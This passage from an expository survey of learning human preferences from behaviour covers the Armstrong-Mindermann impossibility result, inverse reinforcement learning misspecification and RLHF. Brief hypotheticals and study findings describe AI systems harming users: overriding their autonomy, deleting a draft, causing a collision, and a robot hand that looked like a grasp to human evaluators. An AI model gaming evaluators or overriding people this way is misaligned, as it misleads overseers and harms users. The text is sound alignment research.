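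The greedy pair doesn't look degenerate here, because many people do like fruit at lunch and cake in the evening. It becomes absurd when applied to a whole life, because giving her a point for whatever she does implies that she wanted to lose her keys and miss the train.

The degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. Applying a pair's planner to its reward function gives her policy, so one extra instruction turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. Turning a program for the policy into one for a degenerate pair takes only a few instructions. For the indifferent pair, the planner ignores its input and runs the policy, and the reward function returns zero. For the greedy pair, the reward function runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches, while the planner loops through the actions and picks the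 one with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair needs two more minus signs. Adding the same two minus signs to the sensible pair gives the reversed one.

Adding running time to the measure of complexity doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy planner would be slower if it ran the policy once for every action it considers, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a version that recognizes this kind of reward function and runs the policy only once. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which has the simplest one possible, and requiring a simple planner doesn't exclude the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that treats the eater as indifferent at noon and greedy at night.

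### How much of this is proved

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the argument about extra instructions only for programming languages they call *c-reasonable*, in which none of these conversions adds more than c bits to any pair. In such a language, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the simplest pair that fits, and the reversed pair is within c bits of the sensible one.

The result can fail in other languages. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Switching between two languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as you like. Which languages count as reasonable is an old open problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask only for a value of c that seems intuitively low. The reviewer of the submitted draft wanted an upper bound on the corresponding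 constant in that draft, because a large one would make the result much less impressive.

Even a small c matters. If the reversed pair is ten bits longer than the sensible pair, a prior that halves with each extra bit makes it about a thousand times less probable. Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that complexity "fails to distinguish" a reasonable reward function from its negative is therefore a little too strong. But the prior would favour the sensible pair because of a detail of the programming language, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of serving the exact opposite of what someone wants is still a serious risk.

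The degenerate pairs are a greater threat if they are much shorter than the sensible pair. If they were a thousand bits shorter, the prior would favour them so heavily that the AI would never consider the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann believe the gap is large, but they state this as a conjecture, and their arguments for it are mostly qualitative. They take "sensible" to mean "compatible with human judgements about rationality", and they can't formalize it because a formal definition would solve most of the problem.

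Their first piece of evidence is that a sensible pair has to specify a lot. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner for these people has to determine how strong the effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. From the full pair, we could calculate how much someone loses through error in every situation. The eater, for example, loses nothing at noon and one point at night. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs she never loses anything, and under the anti-greedy pair she loses one point at every meal.

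Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that much of this detail isn't in the policy, because it depends on who is judging. A 1984 study by Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. Some of their participants changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two judges would divide the same policy differently, a particular division contains information about the judge as well as the person. Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to make the division and haven't found one.

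This evidence doesn't establish the conjecture. A sensible pair could be enormously complex and still be the shortest way to produce a person's behaviour, which is itself enormously complex. If her brain works by combining something like wants with something like planning, the shortest program for her policy may do the same. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair plus a few extra instructions, so the sensible pair would be simpler. The best reply is the disagreement between judges, which suggests that the policy doesn't contain everything a sensible pair needs. But the shortest program for a brain may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function, in which case somebody still has to decide which parts count as wants. Looking at the program itself might help with that, as a later section discusses.

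### Why the same ambiguity is harmless in physics

Scientists accept that different theories can make identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that defends Armstrong and Mindermann's result, gives the example of "Angel General Relativity", in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could change the probability of this theory relative to general relativity. It doesn't matter which one an engineer believes, because a satellite designed with either will follow the same orbit.

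An AI needs the eater's planner only to find out what she wants, and then it pursues the reward function directly. The pairs of planner and reward function all predict the same behaviour if she is left alone, but they would lead the AI to order different things for her. A commenter on the post suggests that an AI might conclude that people want heroin, because they would seek it out once they had tried it, and that not having tried it yet is their mistake.

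Physics has degenerate theories too. In one, the universe starts out empty and the laws of nature are a list of everything that then happens. This theory fits all the data, but it can't be used to work out what would have happened if things had been different. Some people take this as a sign that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument proves too much, since hardly anyone thinks that simplicity fails in physics. However, a physicist can often test a claim about different circumstances by creating them. The AI already knows what the eater would do in any circumstances, and that knowledge doesn't rule out any of the five pairs.

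*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues that it isn't clear how Occam's razor, however one defines it, is relevant to choosing a policy. The AI could instead compare what it would lose under each explanation, but if it allows every reward function, it is back to tossing a coin.

A small error can also cause a large loss. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result as one reason why human values are hard to specify, and study agents whose values almost match people's. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, and one of the four possible settings makes two trains collide. The agent's values match people's exactly for the other three settings but rank the collision highest, so the agent will cause it if it optimizes hard enough. Cross and colleagues prove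 that, in a finite world where people consider no outcome perfect, any test that allows one wrong value will let some catastrophic agent through.

Even the correct, sensible pair can lead to an uncomfortable result. Under it, the eater gets one point a day out of a possible two, so an AI that maximized her reward function would take the cake away. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude more generally that if people are irrational, the robot that serves them best will not leave them in charge. They note that their formalism cannot represent self-determination.

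### Kasparov's reversed goals

Stuart Russell accepts that people are irrational but denies that this makes it impossible to learn their preferences from behaviour. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Human Compatible*, he imagines that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game but kept playing the best moves because his way of making decisions was completely reversed, and that his apparent delight at winning was really misery, reversed in the same way. Russell traces the idea to the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on "radical interpretation" and objects that it makes the word "preference" meaningless. He argues that it makes no sense to say someone wants to win if he resigns whenever he has an obvious win, and that it would be "daft" to say someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers coal and keeps making mistakes.

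Russell proposes assuming "minimal rationality", meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one, and working outwards from those cases. When Lee Sedol lost at Go to the program AlphaGo, an observer who assumed perfect rationality would have had to conclude that he wanted to lose. Minimal rationality allows for his failure because the winning move was hard to find.

The proposal resembles the way Everitt and colleagues get around their own theorem. They assume that the sensor is reliable in certain states, such as when the robot is back in the laboratory, and that it fails in only a limited number of others. For human preferences, choices that are obvious to the person making them would play the same role as the laboratory, because they could be assumed to reflect what the person prefers.

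For the eater, minimal rationality excludes the reversed pair, under which she picks the wrong food at noon when the right one is in front of her. But it also counts against the sensible pair. Choosing between fruit and cake is no harder at night than at noon, so the assumption suggests that she wants the cake. The smoker's choice is just as easy, so the assumption would suggest that she wants to smoke. Interpreting choices also requires context. A grandmaster playing a small child may be trying to lose, and may fail because the child misses the opening he has left. To recognize what he wants, an observer has to know something about parents and children that isn't in the moves.

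Russell doesn't think the two sides radically disagree, and says the difference is perhaps one of emphasis. This seems right, because minimal rationality is itself a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out inferring preferences with the help of such an assumption.

### How people read one another

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree on what they infer. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether people do this through something like IRL. Their model assumes that a person adds up the value of everything in each option and then chooses by the softmax rule. The model uses Bayes' rule to infer those values from the choice.

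In the first experiment, 85 students ranked 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested a liking for an item, X. For 43 of the students, the options were bags of candy. Somebody who takes a single piece of X over four other single candies gives strong evidence of liking X, but somebody who takes a bag of four candies over a bag of one may just want more candy. The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement, even though the researchers had not fitted the model to the students' answers. They did fit a rival model to those answers, using ten features of each choice, such as the number of items passed up. Its correlation averaged 0.77 on choices held back from the fitting.

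The other 42 students saw the same 47 diagrams, but were told that the items were electric shocks and ranked the choices by how well the person seemed to tolerate X. Many of the rankings changed substantially. Choosing X and A together over B alone is weak evidence of liking candy X, since two candies are better than one, but accepting two shocks when one was available suggests that neither shock is very bad. The model reproduced the change, with a correlation of 0.90, though only after the researchers had built in an expectation of negative values. It was also less convincing for individuals here, because a rule based on a single feature fitted better than the model for 21 of the 39 students in the analysis.

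In the second experiment, 160 people compared pairs of choices, including a case that an earlier theory couldn't resolve. Lee takes a bag containing X and A, giving up two other bags of two candies each. Rachel takes X alone, giving up two single candies. Lee gives up more, but Rachel's choice is more specific to X. People judged that Rachel liked X more, as the model predicted. In the third experiment, 30 people judged whether making the same choice several times is stronger evidence of a preference than making it once. If people always chose what they liked best, repeating a choice would add no evidence. The participants thought repeated choices were stronger evidence, so they did not expect perfect rationality.

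These experiments measured whether people reason like the model. They could not measure whether that reasoning is right, because the people making the choices were hypothetical and had no true preferences to check against. The comparison between candy and shocks is the most useful part here. The students saw identical patterns of behaviour but drew different conclusions, because they already believed that people want candy and don't want shocks, which they could not have learned from the diagrams.

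Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that people can infer one another's preferences because they share normative assumptions. Their theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, so if people's judgements agree, something other than behaviour and simplicity must explain the agreement. Almost everyone would call it a mistake to pay more for chocolate after thinking of a high number, but almost no one would say the same of paying more because it tastes better. Paying less because the seller was rude is harder to classify. People agree most in easy cases, so their agreement is compatible with the cultural differences that Armstrong and Mindermann cite in support of their conjecture.

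Researchers can prove positive results again if they add an assumption about error. For example, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person starts out making mistakes and improves in a specified way, and proves guarantees for some methods of inferring what she wants. The next section covers attempts to learn people's errors from data.

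### Language models as a source of assumptions

People couldn't feasibly write out everything they believe about wants and mistakes, but a language model may have learned much of it from novels, advice columns and court reports, where people often explain what somebody wanted and where they went wrong. An AI could describe the eater's situation to a language model, ask which meal she would regret, and use the answer as its normative assumption.

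Some evidence suggests that current models have learned a good deal about what people want. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The model and the people also placed similar value on several features of a life. But this tests whether the model can predict choices, which the AI in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting can do perfectly. A closer test would measure whether the model and the public agree about which of somebody's choices were mistakes.

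A language model learns from text, and writing is a kind of behaviour. In principle, the reversed pair can explain all of that text, if people want the opposite of what they say they want and write it by mistake. A developer who uses the model to supply what observation can't is therefore assuming that people's written judgements about wants and errors are mostly true. That is a normative assumption too, though easier to accept than most. It doesn't settle whose judgements to trust when writers disagree, as Miller's American and Indian participants did.

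## Learning people's systematic errors from data

An AI could try to learn a person's mistakes from her behaviour instead of relying on written judgements about them. The impossibility theorem applies to an AI that considers every possible planner. If the AI considers only a few kinds of error that psychologists have found in real people, behaviour can help it work out which ones a person makes. Evans and colleagues did this for two kinds of error, false beliefs and plans that people make and then abandon.

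### A doughnut shop on the way to lunch

Their account of abandoned plans uses *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 today is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. Thirty days earlier, the same two sums were worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so she planned to wait for the $110. An ordinary discount factor can't produce this reversal, because each day of delay shrinks both sums in the same proportion.

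In the scenario, a person walks to lunch across a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each place gives her one utility on arrival and another one step later, so a doughnut can be pleasant at first and unpleasant afterwards. Suppose doughnuts are worth 6 on arrival and −4 later, and the café is worth 1 on arrival and 5 later. The doughnut shops are four and five steps away. The café is seven steps away, and the shortest route to it passes the farther doughnut shop.

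With k = 1, Alice initially values the café at 1/8 + 5/9, or about 0.68, and the nearest doughnuts at 6/5 − 4/6, or about 0.53, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second doughnut shop, the doughnuts are worth 6 − 4/2 = 4 and the café, two steps further on, is worth about 1.6, so she goes in. Alice is *naive* because she planned as if she would still weigh the options the same way when she got there. Beth has the same tastes but is *sophisticated*, meaning she predicts the temptation. She takes an eight-step route that avoids the shop, since the café is still worth 0.61 to her that way. An observer who assumed that all errors were random would interpret Alice's turn as a random error and might infer from Beth's detour that she likes walking.

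Evans and colleagues' program uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely different possible people are, given the observed walk. Each possible person has particular tastes, beliefs, impatience, randomness and foresight about temptation. From Alice's walk, the program infers that either her choices are very random or she is naive about temptation. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist the doughnuts.

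An AI can't infer Beth's tastes from her walk without also inferring what she believed. If she didn't know the noodle shop was closed, she may have taken the long route to get noodles and then settled for the café, so her walk is evidence that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, the same walk is not evidence of how much she likes them.

In a test with three lunches, a person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, taking Beth's detour. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who judged the same three lunches, 54 percent (±7 points) chose the café. The judges clearly didn't just count visits, but they may have been evenly split, so their judgments only weakly support the program's answer.

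The other experiments were about explanations. In one, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the café gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people saw a single walk with no history and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs or simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program also ranked those explanations higher. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as the standard of correctness, and they named finding an alternative as a priority.

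### Learning the planner with a neural network

Researchers have to list the errors that a program like this considers, and people probably make errors that nobody has listed. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner instead. Their neural network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They adjust the network until its policies match a person's behaviour. They can then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the output matches the same person's behaviour in a new task.

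The impossibility theorem applies to this method too, so it needs extra assumptions. Both versions of the method assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. One version also assumes that the AI knows what she wanted in some tasks, so it can learn how she plans from those tasks and apply that to the others. The other version assumes that she is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the reward functions together.

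They tested both versions on simulated people in random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. The first six simulated people were a perfect planner, a naive discounter, a sophisticated discounter, one who looked only a few steps ahead, one who underestimated the chance of slipping and one who overestimated it. Each also had a noisy copy, for a total of twelve. The score was the reward a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

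| Method (all with the same kind of network) | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0 |
| Assume perfect planning with random slips | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5 |
| Learn the planner, starting from near-optimal | 86.4 |
| Learn the planner and rewards with no starting point | 2.6 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions, but using a network to do it lowered the scores. On the perfect planner's behaviour, an exact calculation that assumed good planning scored 98 percent, while the two learning methods scored between 86 and 89 percent. The exact calculation also beat both learning methods on all five biased people without noise, even though it wrongly assumed they planned well. It failed badly on some of the noisy ones, and scored only 9 percent on the noisy copy of the perfect planner.

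Shah and colleagues suggest that a wrong assumption did so little harm because an observer who assumes perfect planning will still identify the best square if the person eventually reaches it. The same assumption would do much worse with the smoker who wants to stop, because she never reaches the state she wants. Shah and colleagues concluded that AI systems need a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known biases. Better networks would reduce the harm done by approximation, but the last row of the table shows that the method also needs a starting assumption.

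### Good predictions from a wrong reward function

The network without a starting point predicted behaviour best. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72 percent of the perfect planner's moves, while the two learning methods with full assumptions predicted 62 and 64 percent. Yet its reward functions were almost worthless. The exact calculation predicted only 26 percent of the moves, partly because a square often has several equally good moves, but its reward functions scored 98 percent.

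A model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters matches how the person really decides. Shah and colleagues cite a 2017 warning by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans that a wrong model of someone's errors can lead to arbitrarily bad results. Checking the model's predictions may not reveal the problem. Suppose a pianist practises scales for 99 days to play a concert on the hundredth. A model in which she simply loves scales predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the concert but is slightly wrong about her timetable could easily predict fewer days correctly.

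Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Suppose each paper really takes her 32 days, and she can start either 40 or 30 days before the deadline. Because she expects to need only 14 days, she thinks she will meet the deadline either way, and she would rather have the ten days free first. If that is worth 2σ to her, where σ is the randomness in the softmax rule, she starts later 88 percent of the time and misses the deadline by two days each time she does.

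Suppose the AI knows that papers take 32 days and assumes that she knows it too. In its model, the two starts differ only in whether the paper will be late, so it infers from the same 88 percent that she has a preference for lateness worth 2σ. Both explanations fit her record exactly, so more papers under the same conditions wouldn't help the AI distinguish between them.

Telling her how long papers take would distinguish a mistaken belief from a taste for lateness. If meeting the deadline is worth 5σ to her, correct beliefs would make the earlier start better by 3σ, and she would choose it 95 percent of the time. The AI's model assumes she already knows how long papers take, so it predicts no change in her behaviour. But an AI that was confident she liked being late would have no reason to tell her.

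Attributing the student's behaviour to the wrong error also gives a wrong answer about what she prefers. Shah and colleagues point out that an AI that explained it by hyperbolic discounting, rather than by her false belief, might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. It might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

### Which wrong models are tolerable

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters which errors in the model are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) identified the harmless errors for the standard models, given unlimited data. An error passes their weaker test if the inferred reward function still has the same best policies as the true one, and passes their stronger test if both functions rank all policies in the same order.

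A model that assumes perfect behaviour fails both tests if it is at all wrong about how the person behaves. The softmax rule does better in a version where the person values each action as if she will choose perfectly from then on. This version passes the weaker test for anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best one most often, whatever the exact probabilities. Both this version and the one used earlier, in which she expects her later choices to be random too, pass the stronger test only if their one error is the amount of randomness.

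The tolerance therefore covers people who are careless but usually right. It does not cover the woman who prefers fruit but takes cake every night, or the smoker who wants to stop but rarely manages to, because both usually take the worse action.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The student's case involves the second error, because she plans with different transition probabilities from those in the AI's model. Skalse and Abate found the result about discount factors surprising, since researchers often choose them somewhat arbitrarily.

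Assuming the wrong discount factor can do harm, for example to the smoker who lights up in 73 percent of her cravings. Suppose she is the contented smoker and her discount factor is 0.95, but the AI assumes 0.9. The trapped smoker's rewards also fit her behaviour at 0.9, so the AI may infer those rewards. If it later learns her real discount factor and plans with it but keeps those rewards, it will calculate that never smoking is better than always smoking by about 5.7 points, when by her own rewards always smoking is better by about 8.1.

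These theorems require the best policies or the ranking to match exactly, so they don't show whether a small error in the model does only a little harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Knowing something about the form of the reward can help. For example, if only a single transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm, because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policy is best.

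### Learners, imperfect experts and short-sighted drivers

Some errors make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with a different reward in each of two directions. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't reveal which one is. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a related result about choices between two options when the facts are unclear. The more uncertain the decisions, the fewer of them an observer needs to infer the person's preferences. For instance, an observer can learn how a doctor weighs a missed illness against a needless treatment from her decisions in doubtful cases, but not from those in obvious ones. The method can work even if the person decides imperfectly.

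Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people whose errors fade with experience, such as someone still finding out which films she likes. They assume that she learns from how much she enjoys each film, which the AI can't see. In one model, her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. An AI can then do nearly as well as her by recommending whatever she chose last. If no film is worth more than one point above another, and she loses at most 100 points to mistakes over 10,000 films, the AI's recommendations would lose her at most 101. But they prove that no method can reliably work out how strong her preferences are in this model. If she settles on thrillers, that shows she likes them best, but not whether she likes them slightly more than comedies or far more.

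In their other model, her estimates of what she likes become accurate, but her choices stay somewhat random. The AI can then infer the sizes of her preferences, up to an added constant, from how often she chooses each option, if it knows how random her choices are. It therefore learns more about her preferences than it would if she learned to choose perfectly. Neither model covers people who keep making the same mistake, such as someone who smokes for forty years.

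Kihyun Kim and colleagues developed a method that needs only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short. They explain that conventional methods can go wrong with imperfect people because they look for the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most probable, and so tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often. Kim and colleagues proved that, in some cases, the error of two standard methods of this kind stays above a fixed size while their own method's error can be as small as you like.

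However, the limits have to be tight for this to be guaranteed. One of their theorems shows that a new demonstrator will narrow the set of possible rewards if her limit is below the share of time she spends on new actions, divided by the number of state-action pairs already seen. If the AI has seen 20 pairs and she spends a tenth of her time on new actions, the guarantee holds when her limit is below 0.005, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1. She might still narrow the set with a looser limit.

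In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) use data from real people. They assume that a person has one reward function but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. Their program trains several planners on the same reward function. Each planner adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for all later rewards. A separate network then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

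The program was tested on 52 people guiding a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. On episodes held out of the training data, it predicted 64.7 percent of the pedestrian moves, against 54.9 percent for a standard method. For driving, the figures were 71.8 and 62.9 percent. The inferred planning depth also correlated with self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity. But the inferred reward function was consistent with the standard method's, so the better predictions are evidence more about how people plan than about what they want.

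### Mistaking means for ends

A woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. If she likes them, an AI should cook them more often. If she only wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a common way of learning rewards confuses the two cases, which can lead to the worst possible result.

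The method belongs to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers or short clips of behaviour and a program learns a reward function from their choices. The program usually assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. But a person may also consider where each clip ends and what is likely to happen next. Such a person would prefer a clip that ends just short of a goal to one that ends far from it, even if neither contains any reward.

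Their example has three states. A common state gives 0 points per step, and an agent that tries to leave it rarely succeeds. Leaving leads to an intermediate state that costs 1 point per step. From there, the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward, M, and returns it to the common state. If M is 100 and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1 in 100 chance of success, an agent that always goes for the goal earns about 0.97 points per step on average.

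If the learned reward function is correct except that it gives 5 points for the means, the agent will stay at the means. Under the learned function, it gets 5 points per step there, compared with about 1.03 for going on to the goal. Under the true reward function, it gets −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned function can be much further off than that. If people compare single steps from the same starting state and take the future into account, the program learns each state's value, plus a constant, instead of its reward. With the numbers above, it would score the means 97 points above the common state and the goal only 99 above it. The agent would then stay at the means for any M above about 1.01.

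Mistaking a means for an end rewards an agent for staying with the means, whereas the reward added by potential shaping cancels out one step later. The problem is most severe when the goal is hard to revisit and the means is easy to repeat. For example, if the smoker buys nicotine patches in order to quit, an AI that mistook the patches for an end would keep supplying them and might never help her stop using them.

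Something similar happened in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only the three-state example, where a slight confusion leads to the worst outcome. They also acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

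### What the evaluator thinks the AI did

In RLHF, people can also be wrong about the behaviour they are judging. OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using people's judgements of video clips. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but people approved because it looked like a grasp. A program that treats their approval as correct learns to reward this behaviour as well.

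*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating an evaluator's approval as approval of what she believed had happened. Behaviour is described by its features, such as "near the ball" and "holding the ball". The evaluator's score is the sum of what each feature is worth to her, weighted by how strongly she believes it is present. Given her beliefs and scores, the AI can solve for what the features are worth to her.

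The evidence may still be ambiguous. Suppose she gives 5 points to every clip in which she believes the hand is both near the ball and holding it. The AI learns that the two features are worth 5 points together, but not how to divide the points between them. If she also gives 1 point to a clip in which she sees that the hand is near but empty, the AI can infer that being near is worth 1 point and holding is worth 4. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all the clips vary enough to cover every combination of features that can really occur.

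The AI still has to be given a model of what the evaluator believes. One proposal is to build this model from the internal representations of a large AI model. It shows that these need not match the evaluator's own features exactly, as long as a suitable linear translation connects the two sets. The proposal is theoretical, without an experiment to show that it works on real evaluators. An error in the belief model would also mislead the AI. If the model wrongly indicated that the evaluator had mistaken an empty hand for a full one, the AI would ignore her actual opinion of empty hands.

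### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can also keep the same model and change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and the destination earns 50. People then compared pairs of short routes, and the researchers tried to get them to follow one of two rules. Under *partial return*, the better route is the one that earns more points. Under *regret*, it is the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination may be better under partial return but worse under regret.

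In the first experiment, some people saw each route's partial return and others saw its regret. Both groups' answers fitted the corresponding rule better than a control group's did. Each of the three groups had about 40 people. The experiment was a proof of concept, because showing people partial return or regret requires already knowing the reward function.

In the second experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the quantities, with ten people in each group. Each group's answers again moved towards the rule it had learned. Training in regret also improved the reward functions learned from people's answers, but training in partial return led to worse ones than no training, even though it had made people follow the partial return rule more closely. When people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged a different game, only the training in partial return carried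 over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring. The untrained group's answers were already closer to regret than to partial return, which fits the finding that people naturally take the future into account.

The last intervention changed only the question, with nine or ten people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to move answers towards regret but had no significant effect on it. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to move people towards a rule based on expected outcomes, but the question moved them significantly towards regret.

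Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. Their experiments support this only because everyone had learned the same scoring system, and the researchers judged the inferred reward functions against it. Ordinary life has no such system. If we asked the smoker which of two evenings had the better immediate outcomes, she might choose the one with cigarettes, but if we asked which reflected better decisions, she might choose the one without. Both answers could be sincere. But the question about decisions prompts her to apply a standard, and she may be adopting that standard as she answers.

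Training probably reveals a preference when the person already has a settled view and only needs to know which part of it to report, but it may shape the preference when she has no settled view. One check would be to collect answers under both rules, infer a reward function from each set with the matching model, and see whether the two agree. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting both kinds of answer, but because they carry different information. For example, answers based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while answers based on regret show that buying the ticket was a poor decision.

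### What each method assumes

Each method adds something that behaviour alone could not supply, and it is easy to think of people whose preferences each method would infer incorrectly.

| Method | Added assumption | Someone it could misread |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Errors come from false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting or random slips | A shopper who buys whatever is at eye level |
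| Shah and colleagues, some rewards known | She plans the same way in similar tasks, and the AI knows what she wanted in some of them | Someone who is careful with her employer's money and careless with her own |
| Shah and colleagues, no rewards known | She plans the same way in similar tasks and is close to optimal | A smoker who wants to stop and never does |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Her mistakes, apart from random ones, fade with experience | Someone who underestimates every deadline of her career |
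| Kihyun Kim and colleagues | Somebody can say how far each person falls short, at most | Someone who does worse than her stated limit |
| Jinil Kim and colleagues | She has one reward function, and how far she looks ahead depends on the situation | A driver who looks far ahead but misjudges speeds |
| Marklund and colleagues, in their model of choice | She judges a clip by its rewards plus the true value of where it ends | Someone who eats vegetables because she thinks they cure colds |
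| Lang and Forré | The AI has an adequate model of what she believes happened | An evaluator who noticed the empty hand |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | She can learn to answer by a rule without changing what she wants | Someone who had no opinion until she heard the question |

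## What choices reveal about the program in the brain

All the methods so far have to assume something about how people make mistakes. An AI that knew the program a person's brain runs could look at how the mistakes arise instead of guessing. It would still have to work out which parts of the program count as preferences, which is a separate problem. But first it has to infer the program, and usually its only evidence is the person's behaviour.

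### A commuter and a closed road

A man drives to work along the river every morning, although he could have taken a new bridge for the past two years. At least two programs could produce this behaviour. A habit program turns left at the end of his street because he has always turned left. A planning program compares the routes each morning and picks the one he expects to like better. The difference matters to an AI trying to infer whether he prefers the river road. If he plans, he has compared the routes hundreds of times and nearly always expected to like the river road better, but if he acts from habit, he may never have considered the bridge.

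The AI can apply Bayes' rule to programs just as it did to reward functions. For a program λ and a record of behaviour h,

P(λ | h) ∝ P(h | λ) × P(λ)

Suppose the AI starts with a probability of 0.7 for habit and 0.3 for planning, and both programs take the river road on 98 percent of ordinary mornings. The probability of seeing the river road on 200 mornings in a row is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.018, under either program. Because the two probabilities are equal, they cancel in Bayes' rule, and the posterior is still 0.7 and 0.3.

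Then the river road closes for repairs, and he hears about it on the radio at breakfast. He takes the bridge from the start. He would do this with probability 0.95 under the planning program and 0.1 under the habit program, which would otherwise have him drive to the barrier.

| Program | Prior | Probability of taking the bridge | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.070 | 0.20 |
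| Planning | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.80 |

If he had driven to the barrier, the probability that he plans would have fallen to about 0.02. In both cases, the AI learns more from one unusual morning than from 200 ordinary ones.

The AI has only considered two programs, though. He may just follow his phone's directions, which send him along the river on most days and over the bridge when the river road is closed. The closure doesn't distinguish this program from planning, but a closure on a day when his phone was dead would. The AI can keep distinguishing programs this way as long as it can find a situation in which two of them would produce different behaviour.

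For some pairs of programs, there is no such situation. Two programs are *behaviourally equivalent* if they give the same probability to every action after every possible history. Bayes' rule for comparing two programs is

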